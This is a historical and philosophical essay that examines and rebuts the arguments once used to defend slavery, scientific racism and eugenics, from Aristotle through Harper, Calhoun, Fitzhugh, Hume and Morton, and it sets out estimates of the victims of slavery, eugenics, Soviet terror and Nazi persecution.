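# Intellectual justifications for slavery, eugenics and totalitarian violence

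## Which arguments and events is this about?

Educated people have defended slavery in writing since antiquity, and in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries they also defended racial hierarchy, compulsory sterilisation, political terror and mass murder. These writers include philosophers, clergymen, judges, geneticists and professors of law, and some of their work is very skilful. Historians study what this literature contributed to the institutions it defended, while philosophers and psychologists look in it for evidence of how moral reasoning fails.

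In 1837 the judge William Harper defended slavery in his *Memoir on Slavery*, which he delivered to a South Carolina learned society at its annual meeting in Columbia. He picked apart the best-known phrases of the Declaration of Independence, set out his opponents' replies, and admitted that the men who had begun and carried on the African slave trade could hardly be justified. He told his audience that slaveholders should repent if they were tyrants, but that if they were not, "let us enlighten our minds and fortify our hearts" to defend the institution. Nearly all of the rest of the memoir argues that they were not. It was published in Charleston the next year and reprinted in Philadelphia in 1853, beside essays by a governor and a professor, in Harper, Hammond and colleagues' *The Pro-Slavery Argument*. At the 1860 census, 57 per cent of South Carolina's people were slaves.

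### Five bodies of argument

Harper belongs to proslavery thought, which is much older than scientific racism, eugenics, or the defences of Soviet terror and Nazi persecution. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle set out the doctrine of natural slavery, which holds that some people are by nature fit to be ruled as slaves and benefit from it. Church Fathers and medieval theologians accepted slavery on partly different grounds. From 1787, a lobby of West India planters campaigned in Britain against abolition, mainly addressing Parliament. After about 1830, writers in the American South developed the positive-good argument, which claims that slavery benefits slaves, masters and society. Many of their readers were also Southern. Slavery remained legal in some countries for a century after that debate ended. Saudi Arabia abolished it in 1962 and Mauritania in 1981.

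Nobody has a total for slavery's victims, and the best count covers only the Atlantic trade. SlaveVoyages (2008), an online database of slaving voyages between 1514 and 1866, estimates that 12.5 million captives left Africa and 10.7 million landed. Most of the other 1.8 million died at sea. A higher estimate puts the number who left at 15.4 million. None of these figures includes people born into slavery, who by 1860 made up nearly all of the 3.95 million slaves in the United States.

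Scientific racism is the use of measurement, statistics or biology to support a ranking of races. *Eugenics and Scientific Racism*, from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, traces it to the misuse of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century advances in medicine, anatomy and statistics. Its proponents were mostly physicians and naturalists in Europe and the United States, who wrote for scientific societies and later also for legislators. It has no death toll of its own because it did harm by helping to defend slavery, colonial rule and eventually Nazi racial law.

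The English statistician Francis Galton coined the word eugenics in 1883 for the project of improving a population's heredity by influencing who has children. By the 1920s the movement had support in countries including Germany, the United States, Britain, Italy, Mexico and Canada. Its advocates mainly addressed health officials, lawmakers and judges. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) counts at least 60,000 people sterilised against their will under the laws of 30 American states. The Conversation's *Forced sterilization policies in the US targeted minorities and those with disabilities* gives a similar total but counts 32 states. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) estimates that special courts in Germany ordered about 400,000 sterilisations after 1933. Hundreds of women died from the operation.

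The Bolsheviks were the first to defend Soviet terror. Trotsky wrote *Terrorism and Communism* as a reply to the German socialist Karl Kautsky, and over the next three decades sympathisers in Western Europe and America defended the terror to readers who lived far from the camps. The figures here need more care than the others. In *The scale of Soviet political terror*, Zhemkova adds up official reports for the Russian human rights organisation Memorial. She counts 1.0 to 1.1 million people shot in political cases over the whole Soviet period, and 11 to 11.5 million repressed for political reasons, more than half of them by deportation.

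The killing peaked in 1937 and 1938. Records of the NKVD, the security police, show that 682,000 people were shot in those two years. Ellman (2002), in *Soviet Repression Statistics*, estimates that repression caused between 950,000 and 1.2 million deaths in the same period. Taken literally, the records yield 834,000 deaths, made up of the 682,000 shot, 150,000 who died in detention and 2,000 extra executions in ordinary criminal cases. But the records omit some killings and undercount deaths in the camps, where commanders released dying prisoners, which improved their reported death rates. Ellman therefore raises the minimum to 950,000. For the maximum, he allows 850,000 police killings, 200,000 deaths in detention and 5,000 extra criminal executions, then assumes that a quarter of the 644,000 prisoners listed as released were dead by the end of 1938, for a total of 1,216,000. The historian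 Robert Conquest's estimate of two to three million rests largely on memoirs and other unofficial testimony, which Ellman considers useful for understanding the terror but unreliable for numbers.

Famine killed far more people than executions did. Levchuk, Wolowyna and colleagues (2020), in *Regional 1932–1933 Famine Losses*, estimate 3.94 million excess deaths in Ukraine and 3.32 million in Russia between 1932 and 1934, excluding Kazakhstan. Levchuk has put the total for the whole Soviet Union at 8.7 million, according to Ukrinform's *Holodomor killed 3 million Ukrainians in half a year*. Historians dispute whether these deaths count as terror. Some blame forced collectivisation and grain seizures across the whole country, with bad harvests playing a part. Others hold that from late 1932 the government used hunger as a weapon against the peasants of Ukraine and the neighbouring Kuban. The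 regional pattern lends the second view some support, since the worst Ukrainian losses were around Kyiv and Kharkiv, not in the main grain districts. Either way, it is safer to count famine deaths separately from executions.

The defence of Nazi persecution comes mainly from Germany between 1933 and 1945, though it reused arguments that some physicians and jurists had published in the 1920s. Professionals wrote much of it for other professionals. USHMM's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* counts six million Jews killed by Nazi Germany and its allies and collaborators, along with around 3.3 million Soviet prisoners of war, around 1.8 million non-Jewish Poles, at least 250,000 and possibly as many as 500,000 Roma, and 250,000 to 300,000 people with disabilities who lived in institutions.

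Some counts of disabled victims are lower, partly because they cover fewer killings. The figure of 70,000 covers only T-4, the programme of gassing adults that ran from January 1940 to August 1941. A separate USHMM estimate of 200,000 covers all the euthanasia programmes to 1945. It is still lower than the museum's own larger count, perhaps because that count includes killings by Germany's allies. A grand total would mean very little because the tolls overlap. For example, the 400,000 people sterilised by German courts belong to the histories of both eugenics and Nazism.

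### Sophistry, rationalisation and what arguments are for

Sophistry is reasoning that persuades although it is unsound, whether or not its author believes it. *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024), an article on machine persuasion and its Greek ancestry, adds the condition that the sophist knows the argument is faulty, or at least that it could well be. That condition suits a hired advocate or a program built to deceive, but it works poorly for historical cases. Nobody can now establish how much Harper privately doubted his own case, and a bad argument may persuade an audience just as well when it is sincere.

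Rationalisation is reasoning that defends a conclusion a person already holds because of something else, such as interest or loyalty. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, illustrate it with a woman who receives a $20 note in change instead of a $1 note. She tells herself that the newspaper seller is a fool, that he sold her wet papers last week, and that everyone keeps extra change anyway. She is not lying, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis exclude deliberate lies from rationalisation. They require that the person accept the justification at least weakly and for the moment.

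They offer two questions to test for rationalisation. If these reasons had been unavailable, would she have stayed just as confident and looked for others? If she had not wanted the money, would she have found the reasons good enough? Answering yes to the first and no to the second suggests rationalisation but does not prove it. Her conclusion could still be true even if she was rationalising, because a biased search sometimes turns up a good argument.

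Harper anticipated the second question. He praised a fellow defender of slavery, the writer James Paulding, because Paulding did not live among slaveholders, so no one could call his mind "warped by interest". Harper was trying to show that a disinterested person would find the reasons sufficient, but he also conceded that people had grounds to wonder about the motives of defenders who did live among slaveholders.

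A bad moral argument can have at least three effects. It can persuade someone of a conclusion they did not hold. It can give an excuse to someone who already holds the conclusion and wants to feel justified. It can also silence a doubter who is still unconvinced but has no answer ready.

Harper complained that Thomas Dew's earlier review of the Virginia debates on slavery had no effect whatever outside the slave states. In the South, he said, it had taught people about their own institutions and turned back a "monstrous tide of folly and madness", by which he meant the movement for emancipation in Virginia. Harper was a partisan, and his account doesn't show whether the Virginians who gave up on emancipation had come to agree with Dew or had merely stopped arguing.

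Harper's central claim looks well suited to the last of the three jobs. He said only that no human intellect could prove it would be better if slavery did not exist, and declined to say that it ought to exist. Being unable to produce that proof is enough to stop a listener with a bad conscience, even if he agrees with nothing Harper says.

### False facts and bad principles

Moral arguments of this kind can be wrong in their facts or in their principles. Eugenics is a clear example of factual error. Its supporters believed that people inherit intelligence and social behaviour as simply as Mendel's peas inherited their traits, which NHGRI describes as a misunderstanding of Mendelian genetics. Evidence eventually corrected this error, as it can with other factual errors.

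Harper argued from the order of nature and of God that beings of superior faculties "should control and dispose of those who are inferior". No evidence could correct this principle, but it can be tested by granting the factual claims and asking whether the conclusion follows. Harper reported that his opponents did this, telling him that even if black people were naturally inferior, they would be "not less entitled to the rights of humanity". He never quite answers this objection, which does not depend on whether the claim of inferiority is true.

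Most arguments contain both kinds of error, and correcting one can leave the other in place. In the 1930s, leading British and American geneticists increasingly criticised the eugenic organisations for their simplistic account of heredity. Yet in the same decade, as USHMM recounts, sterilisation gained new supporters who wanted to save money on institutions and poor relief, and rates rose in some American states. These supporters kept the principle that a state may sterilise people for the general good, but defended it with claims about public spending instead of the discredited biology.

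An argument can also fail because its conclusion does not follow from its premises. *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* gives this example: if milder punishments deter crime, we should not use capital punishment; they do not deter crime; therefore we should use it. Both premises could be true and the conclusion false. In moral arguments, though, one can usually turn a gap like this into a bad premise by writing out what the author left unsaid. Harper begins by observing that slavery has existed almost everywhere, and infers that it is "deeply founded in the nature of man". This does not show that slavery is right unless one adds that whatever is nearly universal is permissible, a principle that would also justify war and murder.

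### Hindsight and unequal guilt

Historians single out these doctrines because everyone knows how they ended, which makes them risky to use as evidence. If all five share some feature, such as an appeal to necessity, we cannot tell from these failures alone whether it is a warning sign or is common in moral arguments of every kind, including those that turned out right.

Harper saw the abolitionists as fanatics. They told him that one must do right whatever the consequences, and he concluded that something in the subject "darkens and confuses the understandings" of those who discuss it. Later readers see the same confusion in him. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn against this kind of accusation, because quickly assuming that other people are rationalising can itself be a rationalisation, a comfortable way to dismiss what they say.

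Some people at the time objected to slavery and sterilisation, so it would be the opposite mistake to suppose that nobody could have known better. SlaveVoyages opens by observing that just over two centuries ago Europeans saw no moral difference between shipping slaves and textiles or wheat. That may be fair for most of the trade's history, but it is too generous for its last decades, since a British campaign against the trade began in 1783. By 1837 Harper was complaining that the civilised world had already made up its mind about slavery and would not listen to the South. Sterilisation also met opposition at the time, from Catholics who objected to interference with reproduction and from liberals who objected on grounds of individual rights.

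The people who made these arguments differed greatly in motive and guilt. W. E. B. Du Bois, Helen Keller and Winston Churchill supported eugenics. USHMM records that nearly all of Germany's better-known geneticists, psychiatrists and anthropologists went further and sat at some point on the courts that ordered sterilisations. Others had rejected killing patients as a eugenic measure but came to support it in wartime, for the good of the Fatherland. Discussing these people together implies that their arguments are worth comparing, but not that Aristotle, or a magazine writer who excused Stalin from a distance, was as guilty as the physicians who chose which disabled children would die, usually without having seen them.

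## How did philosophers and clergy argue that slavery was right?

### Aristotle's natural slave

Some Greeks in the fourth century BC already thought slavery unjust. Aristotle, in his *Politics*, reports their view that the difference between slave and free exists only by law, and that slavery interferes with nature and is therefore wrong. His doctrine of natural slavery, in the first book, is his answer to them. It runs roughly as follows:

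1. A household cannot live without tools, and some of its tools have to be alive. A slave is a living tool who belongs entirely to the master.
2. Wherever parts make up a whole, one part rules and another obeys. The soul rules the body, for example, and people rule tame animals. This is good for the part that obeys as well as the part that rules.
3. The part that has reason and foresight should rule.
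4. Some human beings differ from others as much as the body differs from the soul. They can follow reasoning that someone else supplies, but they have "no deliberative faculty at all", and bodily work is the best they can do.
5. Such people are better off under a master, as tame animals are.
6. For them, therefore, slavery is both useful and right.

Aristotle argues that masters need slaves and that some people need masters because they cannot deliberate. He admits that the masters' need depends on technology, since no master would want a slave if shuttles could weave by themselves. That need explains why people buy slaves, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to be one. The moral argument therefore depends on the claim that some people cannot deliberate, and Aristotle offers no way to identify them. He writes that nature intends slaves to have strong bodies and free men upright ones, but that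 the opposite often happens. Birth doesn't reliably identify them either, because good parents do not always have good children.

Aristotle concedes more about prisoners of war, who by Greek custom belonged to the victors. He grants that critics of this custom "have in a certain way right on their side", because the war may have been unjust and because capture could enslave men of the highest rank. Conquest can therefore enslave people who are not slaves by nature. Since war and the slave trade supplied many of Greece's slaves, his argument justifies holding only an unknown fraction of them. Yet he soon adds that war is naturally just against people whom nature meant to be ruled and who refuse to submit.

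People who need others to decide for them, such as small children and adults with advanced dementia, need guardians who must act for their benefit. But Aristotle concedes in the third book of the *Politics* that a master rules mainly for his own advantage and only incidentally for the slave's. In the seventh book he advises masters to offer slaves freedom as a reward, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that some people are by nature better off as slaves.

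### Sepúlveda and Las Casas at Valladolid

Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a Spanish priest and scholar with ties to the royal court, translated Aristotle's *Politics* into Latin and applied its arguments to America. His *On the Just Causes for War against the Indians*, written in about 1544, is a dialogue in which a philosopher, Democrates, answers the doubts of a nobleman, Leopold. His chief opponent was Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and former bishop of Chiapa who first arrived in the West Indies in 1502. In 1550 the emperor Charles V suspended the wars of conquest and had a council of theologians and jurists hear both men at Valladolid. Hernandez, in *The Las Casas-Sepúlveda Controversy*, lists four grounds on which Sepúlveda defended war: the Indians were barbarians, they committed crimes against natural law, they killed innocent people, and they needed instruction in the Christian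 faith.

On the first ground, Sepúlveda held that the Indians were as inferior to Spaniards "as children to adults". He knew that Mexico had cities, trade and elected kings. In the longer extracts printed in Columbia College's *The New World*, Democrates replies that these prove only that the Mexicans are not bears or monkeys, and that their willing obedience to their kings shows they were born for slavery. The Indians could hardly have changed his mind, because he treated obedience as servility and resistance to Spain as a refusal of their natural rulers, which was itself a cause of just war.

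In *In Defense of the Indians*, Las Casas argued that Aristotle's doctrine did not apply to the Indians, without disputing the doctrine itself. Aristotle had also described barbarians who governed themselves lawfully under kings, and Las Casas argued that peoples with cities, judges and contracts plainly belonged in that group. He then pointed out that Roman writers had called the Spaniards wild and barbarous, and asked whether the Romans would have been right to share them out as labourers and send them down the mines. Finally, he granted Sepúlveda's facts for the sake of argument. Even if the Indians lacked intelligence, he wrote, more intelligent people would have no right to subdue them, because natural law gives people many duties that nobody may force them to perform. This third reply is the strongest because it holds whatever the Indians' abilities were.

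Las Casas answered the argument for punishing crimes against nature, which were idolatry, sodomy and cannibalism, by saying that punishment requires jurisdiction. Christian kings, at least in theory, did not punish even the Jews and Muslims in their own lands for their beliefs, and he argued that they had no authority over unbelievers elsewhere. He was not defending religious freedom in general, because he thought a Christian ruler could punish heretics.

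Sepúlveda's argument from human sacrifice was harder to answer. He estimated that the Mexicans had sacrificed more than 20,000 people a year, and that thirty years of Spanish rule had therefore saved 600,000. In his written replies, Las Casas put the number at fewer than fifty a year and said that twenty million Indians had died since the Spaniards came. *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation* (Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes, 2023) translates these replies in full. Neither man had a reliable count, and disease caused many of the deaths that Las Casas blamed on conquest. But his argument holds even if his figures are far off. If Sepúlveda's 600,000 is right and disease killed nine-tenths of the twenty million, conquest would still have killed more than three people for every one it saved.

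Sepúlveda had accepted this sort of reasoning about royal succession, but he did not extend it to the Indians. In the dialogue, Leopold asks whether a kingdom should pass to a wiser younger brother instead of the heir. Democrates says that in principle it should, but that a good doctor leaves a disease alone when the cure may kill the patient.

Sepúlveda agreed that nobody can force another person to believe, but he wanted conquest first so that missionaries could preach in safety. They did face danger, as Indians in Florida had killed the Dominican Luis Cáncer in 1549. He dismissed the objection that the Indians would hate their conquerors, saying that a delirious patient also hates his physician. Las Casas replied that Augustine had used this comparison for heretics, who had made a promise at baptism, and pointed out that Sepúlveda had added the word "infidels" to one of Augustine's sentences.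 He also argued that Christ had told the apostles to shake the dust from their feet and leave any town that would not listen, and that soldiers who robbed and killed would only teach people to hate the religion they brought.

The council gave no formal verdict, and both men claimed to have won. Sepúlveda never managed to publish his treatise. The School of Salamanca, a digital edition of texts from the period, attributes this mainly to harsh criticism from the universities of Salamanca and Alcalá. The conquests continued anyway. As a younger man, Las Casas had recommended bringing African slaves to the Americas, which he later regretted.

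### From necessary evil to positive good

Many American slaveholders of the founding generation called slavery an evil that they could not safely end. Thomas Jefferson compared their situation to holding a wolf by the ear. This position implied that they should end slavery once they could. It became harder to defend as the slave population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to more than two million in 1830, and as cotton made slavery more profitable.

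In August 1831 Nat Turner led a slave rebellion in Virginia, and the following January the state's legislature spent two weeks debating abolition. *The January 1832 Debate on Slavery in Virginia* describes the crowds that filled Richmond to listen. Some members wanted the state to free slaves gradually and deport them. Thomas Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary, attacked the plan later that year in his *Review of the Debate*. He argued largely on practical grounds that Virginia could not afford to buy and ship so many people, and that slaves freed without removal would not work and would turn to crime. He was right about the shipping. The American Colonization Society, which settled free black Americans in Liberia, moved fewer than 15,000 people in its first fifty years. But the difficulty of deportation is a reason against freeing slaves only if they cannot stay once freed,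 and Dew supported that claim with little more than his low opinion of them.

Dew drew on both the old defence of slavery and the new one. He admitted that slavery was against the spirit of Christianity but argued that it had civilised mankind and that slaves were happy. In his *Review of the Debate in the Virginia Legislature of 1831 and 1832*, he wrote of the slave that "a merrier being does not exist" and asked why anyone should disturb him with a desire for liberty that he could not understand. He wrote this a year after Turner's rebellion, which was evidence against it. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, explained the mistake in his *Narrative* (1845). He wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy, and that they told strangers they were contented because masters sent spies to find out how they felt.

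In a speech to the Senate on 6 February 1837, since reprinted as *Slavery a Positive Good*, John C. Calhoun of South Carolina defended slavery without apology. He said that where two races of different origin, colour and intellect live together, slavery is "instead of an evil, a good". He added that in every wealthy and civilised society one part had lived on the labour of another, and he compared the old slave, nursed among his family, with the pauper in a European poorhouse. Harper's memoir, from the same year, did not go as far. Calhoun's argument eased a slaveholder's conscience more, because if slavery is good for everyone, nobody has a duty even to look for a way to end it.

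### The argument from scripture

Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist minister in Virginia, defended slavery from scripture in *A Brief Examination of Scripture Testimony on the Institution of Slavery*, published in 1841 and reissued in 1850. He assumed that God would never sanction a sin, then went through the Bible in order to show that God had sanctioned slavery. God blessed Abraham, who owned slaves, and an angel sent the runaway Hagar back to her mistress. The law of Moses allowed Israelites to buy slaves from neighbouring nations and leave them to their children. Jesus lived in an empire full of slaves and never told anyone to free them. Paul told slaves to obey, and the early churches admitted slaveholders as members. Stringfellow concluded that holding slaves could not be a sin in itself, and that abolitionists who called it one were accusing God. He also thought slavery merciful, because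 it spared the lives of captives and brought Africans to the gospel.

Stringfellow was right about much of the Bible's text, which regulates slavery in several places and nowhere plainly forbids it. Francis Wayland, a Baptist minister and president of Brown University, did not dispute this when he debated the question by letter with Richard Fuller, a South Carolina minister who shared Stringfellow's view. They published the letters in 1845 as *Domestic Slavery Considered as a Scriptural Institution*.

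Wayland denied that the permission to hold slaves given to the ancient Israelites extends to anyone else. The same law allowed polygamy and easy divorce, and Jesus said that Moses had permitted divorce only because of the hardness of people's hearts. Las Casas had made much the same point against Sepúlveda, who cited God's order to destroy the Canaanites. Las Casas replied that an order about one people sets no rule for others. Wayland argued that the New Testament teaches principles, and that no one who loved his neighbour as himself could keep him as a slave. Paul's advice to slaves did not prove that their masters were right, any more than the command to turn the other cheek permits anyone to hit first.

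Fuller had a good answer to part of this. He asked why the apostles would only hint at an objection to slavery when they condemned idolatry and sexual sins that were just as common in the Roman world. Wayland thought that an open ban would have set slaves and masters at war, and that the apostles preferred to change people's hearts first. His explanation is possible, but we can't confirm it or rule it out from the biblical text.

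The scriptural argument has a more serious weakness. Even on Stringfellow's reading of the Bible, it defends at most slavery as the Bible regulates it. Exodus frees a slave whose master knocks out his tooth and sets the death penalty for kidnapping a person to sell. Deuteronomy forbids returning a runaway to his master, but Congress passed a law requiring this in 1850, the year of Stringfellow's new edition. The slaves of the Bible were also not a separate race, so if Abraham's example permits slavery, it permits enslaving white Virginians too. Defenders often cited Noah's curse on Canaan to give slavery a racial basis, but the passage does not mention colour, and Genesis places Canaan's descendants in and around Palestine.

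### Hammond's mud-sill

James Henry Hammond, a planter and senator from South Carolina, turned Calhoun's remark about labour into a general theory. In *The 'Mudsill' Theory* (1858), a reply to William Seward of New York in a debate on whether to admit Kansas as a slave state, Hammond argued that every society needs a class to do its menial work. He called this class the mud-sill, after the lowest timber of a house, which rests on the ground. The work, he said, required strength, docility and loyalty but little intellect, and without a class to do it there could be no other class to lead "progress, civilization, and refinement". He claimed that the South had found a race suited to the task, and that the North's mud-sill was its hired workers, whom he called slaves in all but name. He thought the North's arrangement was crueller and more dangerous because it degraded men of the employers' own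 race and then gave them the vote.

Hammond was partly right about the North. Its mills spun cotton that slaves had picked, and its educated class also depended on people who cooked, dug and carried for very little pay. But he argued that because somebody must do the drudgery, a fixed class must do it for life, and that other people may therefore own that class. Neither conclusion follows. People can share unpleasant work, take turns doing it, do it when young, or demand higher pay for it.

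Lincoln rejected the claim that labourers were a fixed class. In his *Fragment on Slavery*, he recalled that he had been a hired labourer twenty-five years earlier, and wrote that yesterday's hired man works for himself today and will hire others tomorrow. In an 1859 speech to Wisconsin farmers, he rejected the mud-sill theory by name. He said that most people in the free states were neither employers nor employees, and that labourers should be educated because everyone has a head as well as hands. His account fitted Illinois farms better than Massachusetts mills, where many workers had little hope of owning the machines. But if Lincoln was wrong about these workers' prospects, that was a reason to improve their prospects.

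Hammond's premise about intellect is even weaker. In 1834 his state made it a crime to teach a slave to read. The law would have been unnecessary if slaves had been docile and incapable by nature.

### Fitzhugh's slaves without masters

George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, relied heavily on the comparison with hired workers in *Sociology for the South* (1854) and *Cannibals All!* (1857). He argued that a man without property must sell his labour or starve, and that competition among such men lets employers push wages down to what barely keeps a worker alive. In his view, the employer owes the worker nothing when he is sick, old or out of work. A master has paid for his slaves and must feed them from infancy to old age, so he claimed that the master's interest and theirs coincide. Fitzhugh concluded that free workers, whom he called "slaves without masters", give up more of what they produce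 and get less security in return, and that slavery would be kinder for most people of any colour.

Fitzhugh drew heavily on British evidence, and much of it was sound. A parliamentary inquiry of 1842 found small children sitting in the dark in coal mines to open and shut doors, and women dragging coal carts on their hands and knees. Many factory workers had no protection against unemployment except the workhouse. Fitzhugh saw that a contract can be free in law while one party has no real choice, as socialists were also arguing. Northerners who praised free labour often had little to say about this.

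His account of the plantation was much less careful. He judged masters by the duties a kind one might perform and employers by their worst conduct. Economic historians have since found that slave children died at about twice the rate of white children, which is evidence that ownership did not guarantee good care. A master's interest in his property also gave him a reason to work a strong slave hard, and little reason to spend money on a dying one. He could sell a child away from its mother whenever he needed cash, and bring slaves back in chains when they left. A mill owner could dismiss his workers but had neither of these powers.

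Even if some slaves ate better than some mill hands, this would not justify slavery. Measures such as shorter hours, trade unions, sick pay and pensions can remedy the evils Fitzhugh described without anyone owning the workers. By the time he wrote, Britain had already restricted child labour in factories and banned women from underground work in mines.

Henry Hughes, a Mississippi lawyer, claimed the same benefits for the Southern system as Fitzhugh did but rejected the word "slavery". In his *Treatise on Sociology* (1854), he called the system "warranteeism" and argued that the labourer owed work to society and the master guaranteed him a living in return. By this account, a sale transferred only the obligation to work, not the person. In practice, the person was transferred too and could not refuse.

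### Lincoln's reversal

Lincoln wrote a short private note on the logic of these arguments. Editors usually date it to 1 July 1854, but the current edition of Lincoln's *Notes Regarding Slavery* points out that nobody has given any evidence for that day. Its editors are fairly sure only that he wrote it after Congress passed the Kansas–Nebraska Act in May 1854, opening new territory to slavery.

In the note, Lincoln asks why, if A can prove that he may enslave B, B cannot use the same argument to enslave A. He considers three grounds for slavery. If lighter people may enslave darker ones, you must be "slave to the first man you meet" whose skin is fairer than yours. If the ground is intellect, you must be slave to the first man you meet who is cleverer than you. If the master's interest is enough, anyone who can make it his interest to enslave you may do so.

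Whether a slaveholder appeals to colour, intellect or interest, he argues for a rule that could make him a slave too. If the rule is based on colour or intellect, the person he enslaves usually can't turn it against him, but someone fairer or cleverer can, so only the fairest or cleverest person alive is safe. If it is based on interest, even that person could be enslaved, since slaveholder and slave may each profit from owning the other.

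A defender could reply that slavery is justified only when the slave falls below a threshold of reasoning ability, not whenever he is less intelligent than his master. Aristotle made this argument, holding that ruler and subject differ in kind. On his view, a clever man may not enslave a slightly less clever one, because both can deliberate. Lincoln's note does not refute this version, but it rests on a factual claim that can be disproved. The defender has to show that every slave falls below the threshold and every master above it, so one slave as capable as Frederick Douglass is enough to prove him wrong. He must also accept that any white person below the threshold is fit for slavery.

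A defender of slavery might instead argue that one race is, on average, less able than another. But then a person's own abilities would not protect him from being enslaved, and Las Casas's question about the Romans applies again, since Spaniards, Britons and Germans all once belonged to peoples whom Rome considered barbarous. Finally, the defender might argue that only people of African descent may be enslaved. No one could use this rule to enslave a white slaveholder, but it gives no reason for choosing people of African descent.

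Lincoln's questions apply to Fitzhugh as they do to Calhoun, although Fitzhugh seems better placed to answer them because he accepted the conclusion that Lincoln expected to frighten people. He held that slavery was right in principle whatever the slave's colour, and he wrote in *Cannibals All!* that about nineteen people in twenty have a natural right to a guardian or master. Anyone who sincerely agrees that others may enslave him on the same terms is not contradicting himself, but Fitzhugh did not go quite that far. He relied on race again when he assured white Southerners that they need never be slaves, because the South had black ones, and when he treated black people as grown-up children.

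If we hold him to his wider principle, his case depends on whether slavery is good for the slave. Lincoln answered that claim separately in a companion fragment, observing that people who called slavery a good thing never proved it by becoming slaves themselves. A few free black Southerners did ask for masters in the 1850s, often because the law would otherwise have forced them to leave the state where their families lived. Far more enslaved people risked their lives to escape or saved for years to buy their freedom.

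## How was science used to defend slavery and racial hierarchy?

### Hume's footnote and Beattie's reply

Slaveholders who justified slavery by race needed evidence that black people were naturally inferior. From the mid-eighteenth century, philosophers and physicians claimed to provide it.

In his 1748 essay "Of National Characters", the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that government and custom shape a people far more than climate does. Five or six years later he added a footnote saying he suspected that "the negroes, and in general all the other species of men" were naturally inferior to whites. As evidence, he claimed that only whites had ever produced a civilised nation or an eminent individual, and that even the least civilised whites, such as the ancient Germans, had been remarkable for something. He also claimed that none of the black slaves living all over Europe had shown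 any ingenuity, while poor and uneducated white people often rose in the world. He concluded that so uniform a difference, in so many countries and ages, could not have come about "if nature had not made an original distinction". People in Jamaica spoke of one learned black man, probably the poet Francis Williams, but Hume compared him to a parrot that speaks a few words plainly.

Hume condemned slavery in another essay, but others soon used his footnote to defend it, among them the planter Edward Long in his *History of Jamaica* (1774).

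James Beattie, a professor of philosophy at Aberdeen, answered Hume in his *Essay on Truth* in 1770. James Boswell thought he had scourged Hume "till he smarted keenly" (quoted in Watt, *James Beattie (1735-1803)*). Beattie argued that Hume's conclusion would not follow even if his facts were right. The people of Britain and France had been just as uncivilised two thousand years earlier, and saying that a barbarous nation can never be civilised is like saying that an infant can never become a man. Beattie added that nobody could know such facts without having met every black person who ever lived, and that some of Hume's claims were plainly false, since the peoples of Mexico and Peru had governed empires and built great cities. He also argued that a slave in Europe who could not read, had no friends and could do only what his master ordered had little chance of becoming famous for his genius.

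Qu (2025), in *Hume's Cultural Bigotry*, argues that Hume's racism also broke his own rules of reasoning. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume had warned against rash general rules, such as the belief that an Irishman cannot have wit, which people keep even after meeting a witty Irishman. He made much the same mistake when he dismissed a Jamaican scholar's learning by comparing him to a parrot.

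Hume revised the footnote before he died in 1776. The later version, which Asher (2020) quotes in *Rush to Judgement on David Hume*, leaves out the other "species" and confines the claim to black people. It also says there "scarcely ever" was a civilised black nation, where Hume had first written "never". The philosopher John Immerwahr saw the revision as a response to Beattie, whose best examples were American, though *Hume's Revised Racism Revisited* warns that scholars have accepted his theory with too little scrutiny. Whatever Hume's reason, the change damaged his argument, because his only ground for thinking the difference natural was that it was uniform, and it was not uniform if there had been even a few civilised black nations.

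### Morton's skulls and the case for separate races

Unlike Hume, who relied on impressions, the Philadelphia physician Samuel George Morton used measurements. He collected nearly a thousand human skulls and filled them with white pepper seed to measure their capacity. In *Crania Americana* (1839), he reported average capacities of 87 cubic inches for the race he called Caucasian, 83 for Mongolians, 81 for Malays, 80 for Native Americans and 78 for Africans.

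Morton hoped to find out whether God had created the races separately. Differences in skull size alone could not settle this, because the descendants of one couple might have diverged over time. In *Crania Aegyptiaca* (1844), he used ancient Egyptian skulls and monuments to argue that the races had been just as different thousands of years ago. Many of his readers accepted a biblical chronology that put Noah's flood only about 4,200 years in the past. If the races were already distinct soon after the flood, they would have had almost no time to diverge. On the last page he remarked that black people had held the same position in ancient Egypt as in his own day, "that of servants and slaves".

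Josiah Nott, a physician in Alabama, and George Gliddon, an English-born lecturer on Egypt, built on this work in *Types of Mankind* (1854), three years after Morton's death. They argued for polygenesis, the theory that human races had separate origins. They defined a species as a form that stays the same for thousands of years in every climate, and said Egyptian monuments showed that the races had stayed the same. They held that each race's mental powers were as permanent as its skull, and that no black people had ever built a civilisation unaided. They concluded that schooling and freedom could not raise black Americans to the level of whites, and that slavery suited them. Nott also recalled in the book that John C. Calhoun had consulted Gliddon about race in 1844, while negotiating over Texas as Secretary of State.

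The argument depended on the short chronology. If human beings are much older than four thousand years, the Egyptian monuments show only that races change slowly. John Bachman, a clergyman and naturalist in Charleston, had already attacked polygenesis on other grounds in 1850. He pointed out that people of all races have fertile children together, and that breeds of a single domestic species differ as much as human races do. Bachman still supported slavery. Polygenesis even contradicted part of the scriptural defence of slavery, since the appeal to Noah's curse on Canaan required black people to be descended from Noah.

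### Were Morton's measurements biased?

In 1978 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Morton of unconscious bias. Morton had first measured the volume of his skulls by filling them with seed, but he found this unreliable and remeasured them with lead shot. Gould calculated that the change raised the African average by 5.4 cubic inches, but the Native American average by only 2.2 and the Caucasian by 1.8. Because seed, unlike shot, packs down, he suspected that Morton had pressed it harder into the white skulls.

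Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls whose capacity Morton had published. They found only seven serious errors, and the three largest overestimates were for skulls Morton had classed as black or Native American. They also found that Gould had made mistakes, including raising the Native American average by leaving out 34 skulls.

The findings of Lewis and colleagues did not answer Gould's main charge, as Weisberg and Paul (2016) explain in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*. They had confirmed the measurements Morton made with shot, which Gould had always accepted as accurate. Gould suspected the earlier measurements, made with seed. Morton had published the seed measurements for each Native American skull, but for the other races he had given only the average, the largest and the smallest.

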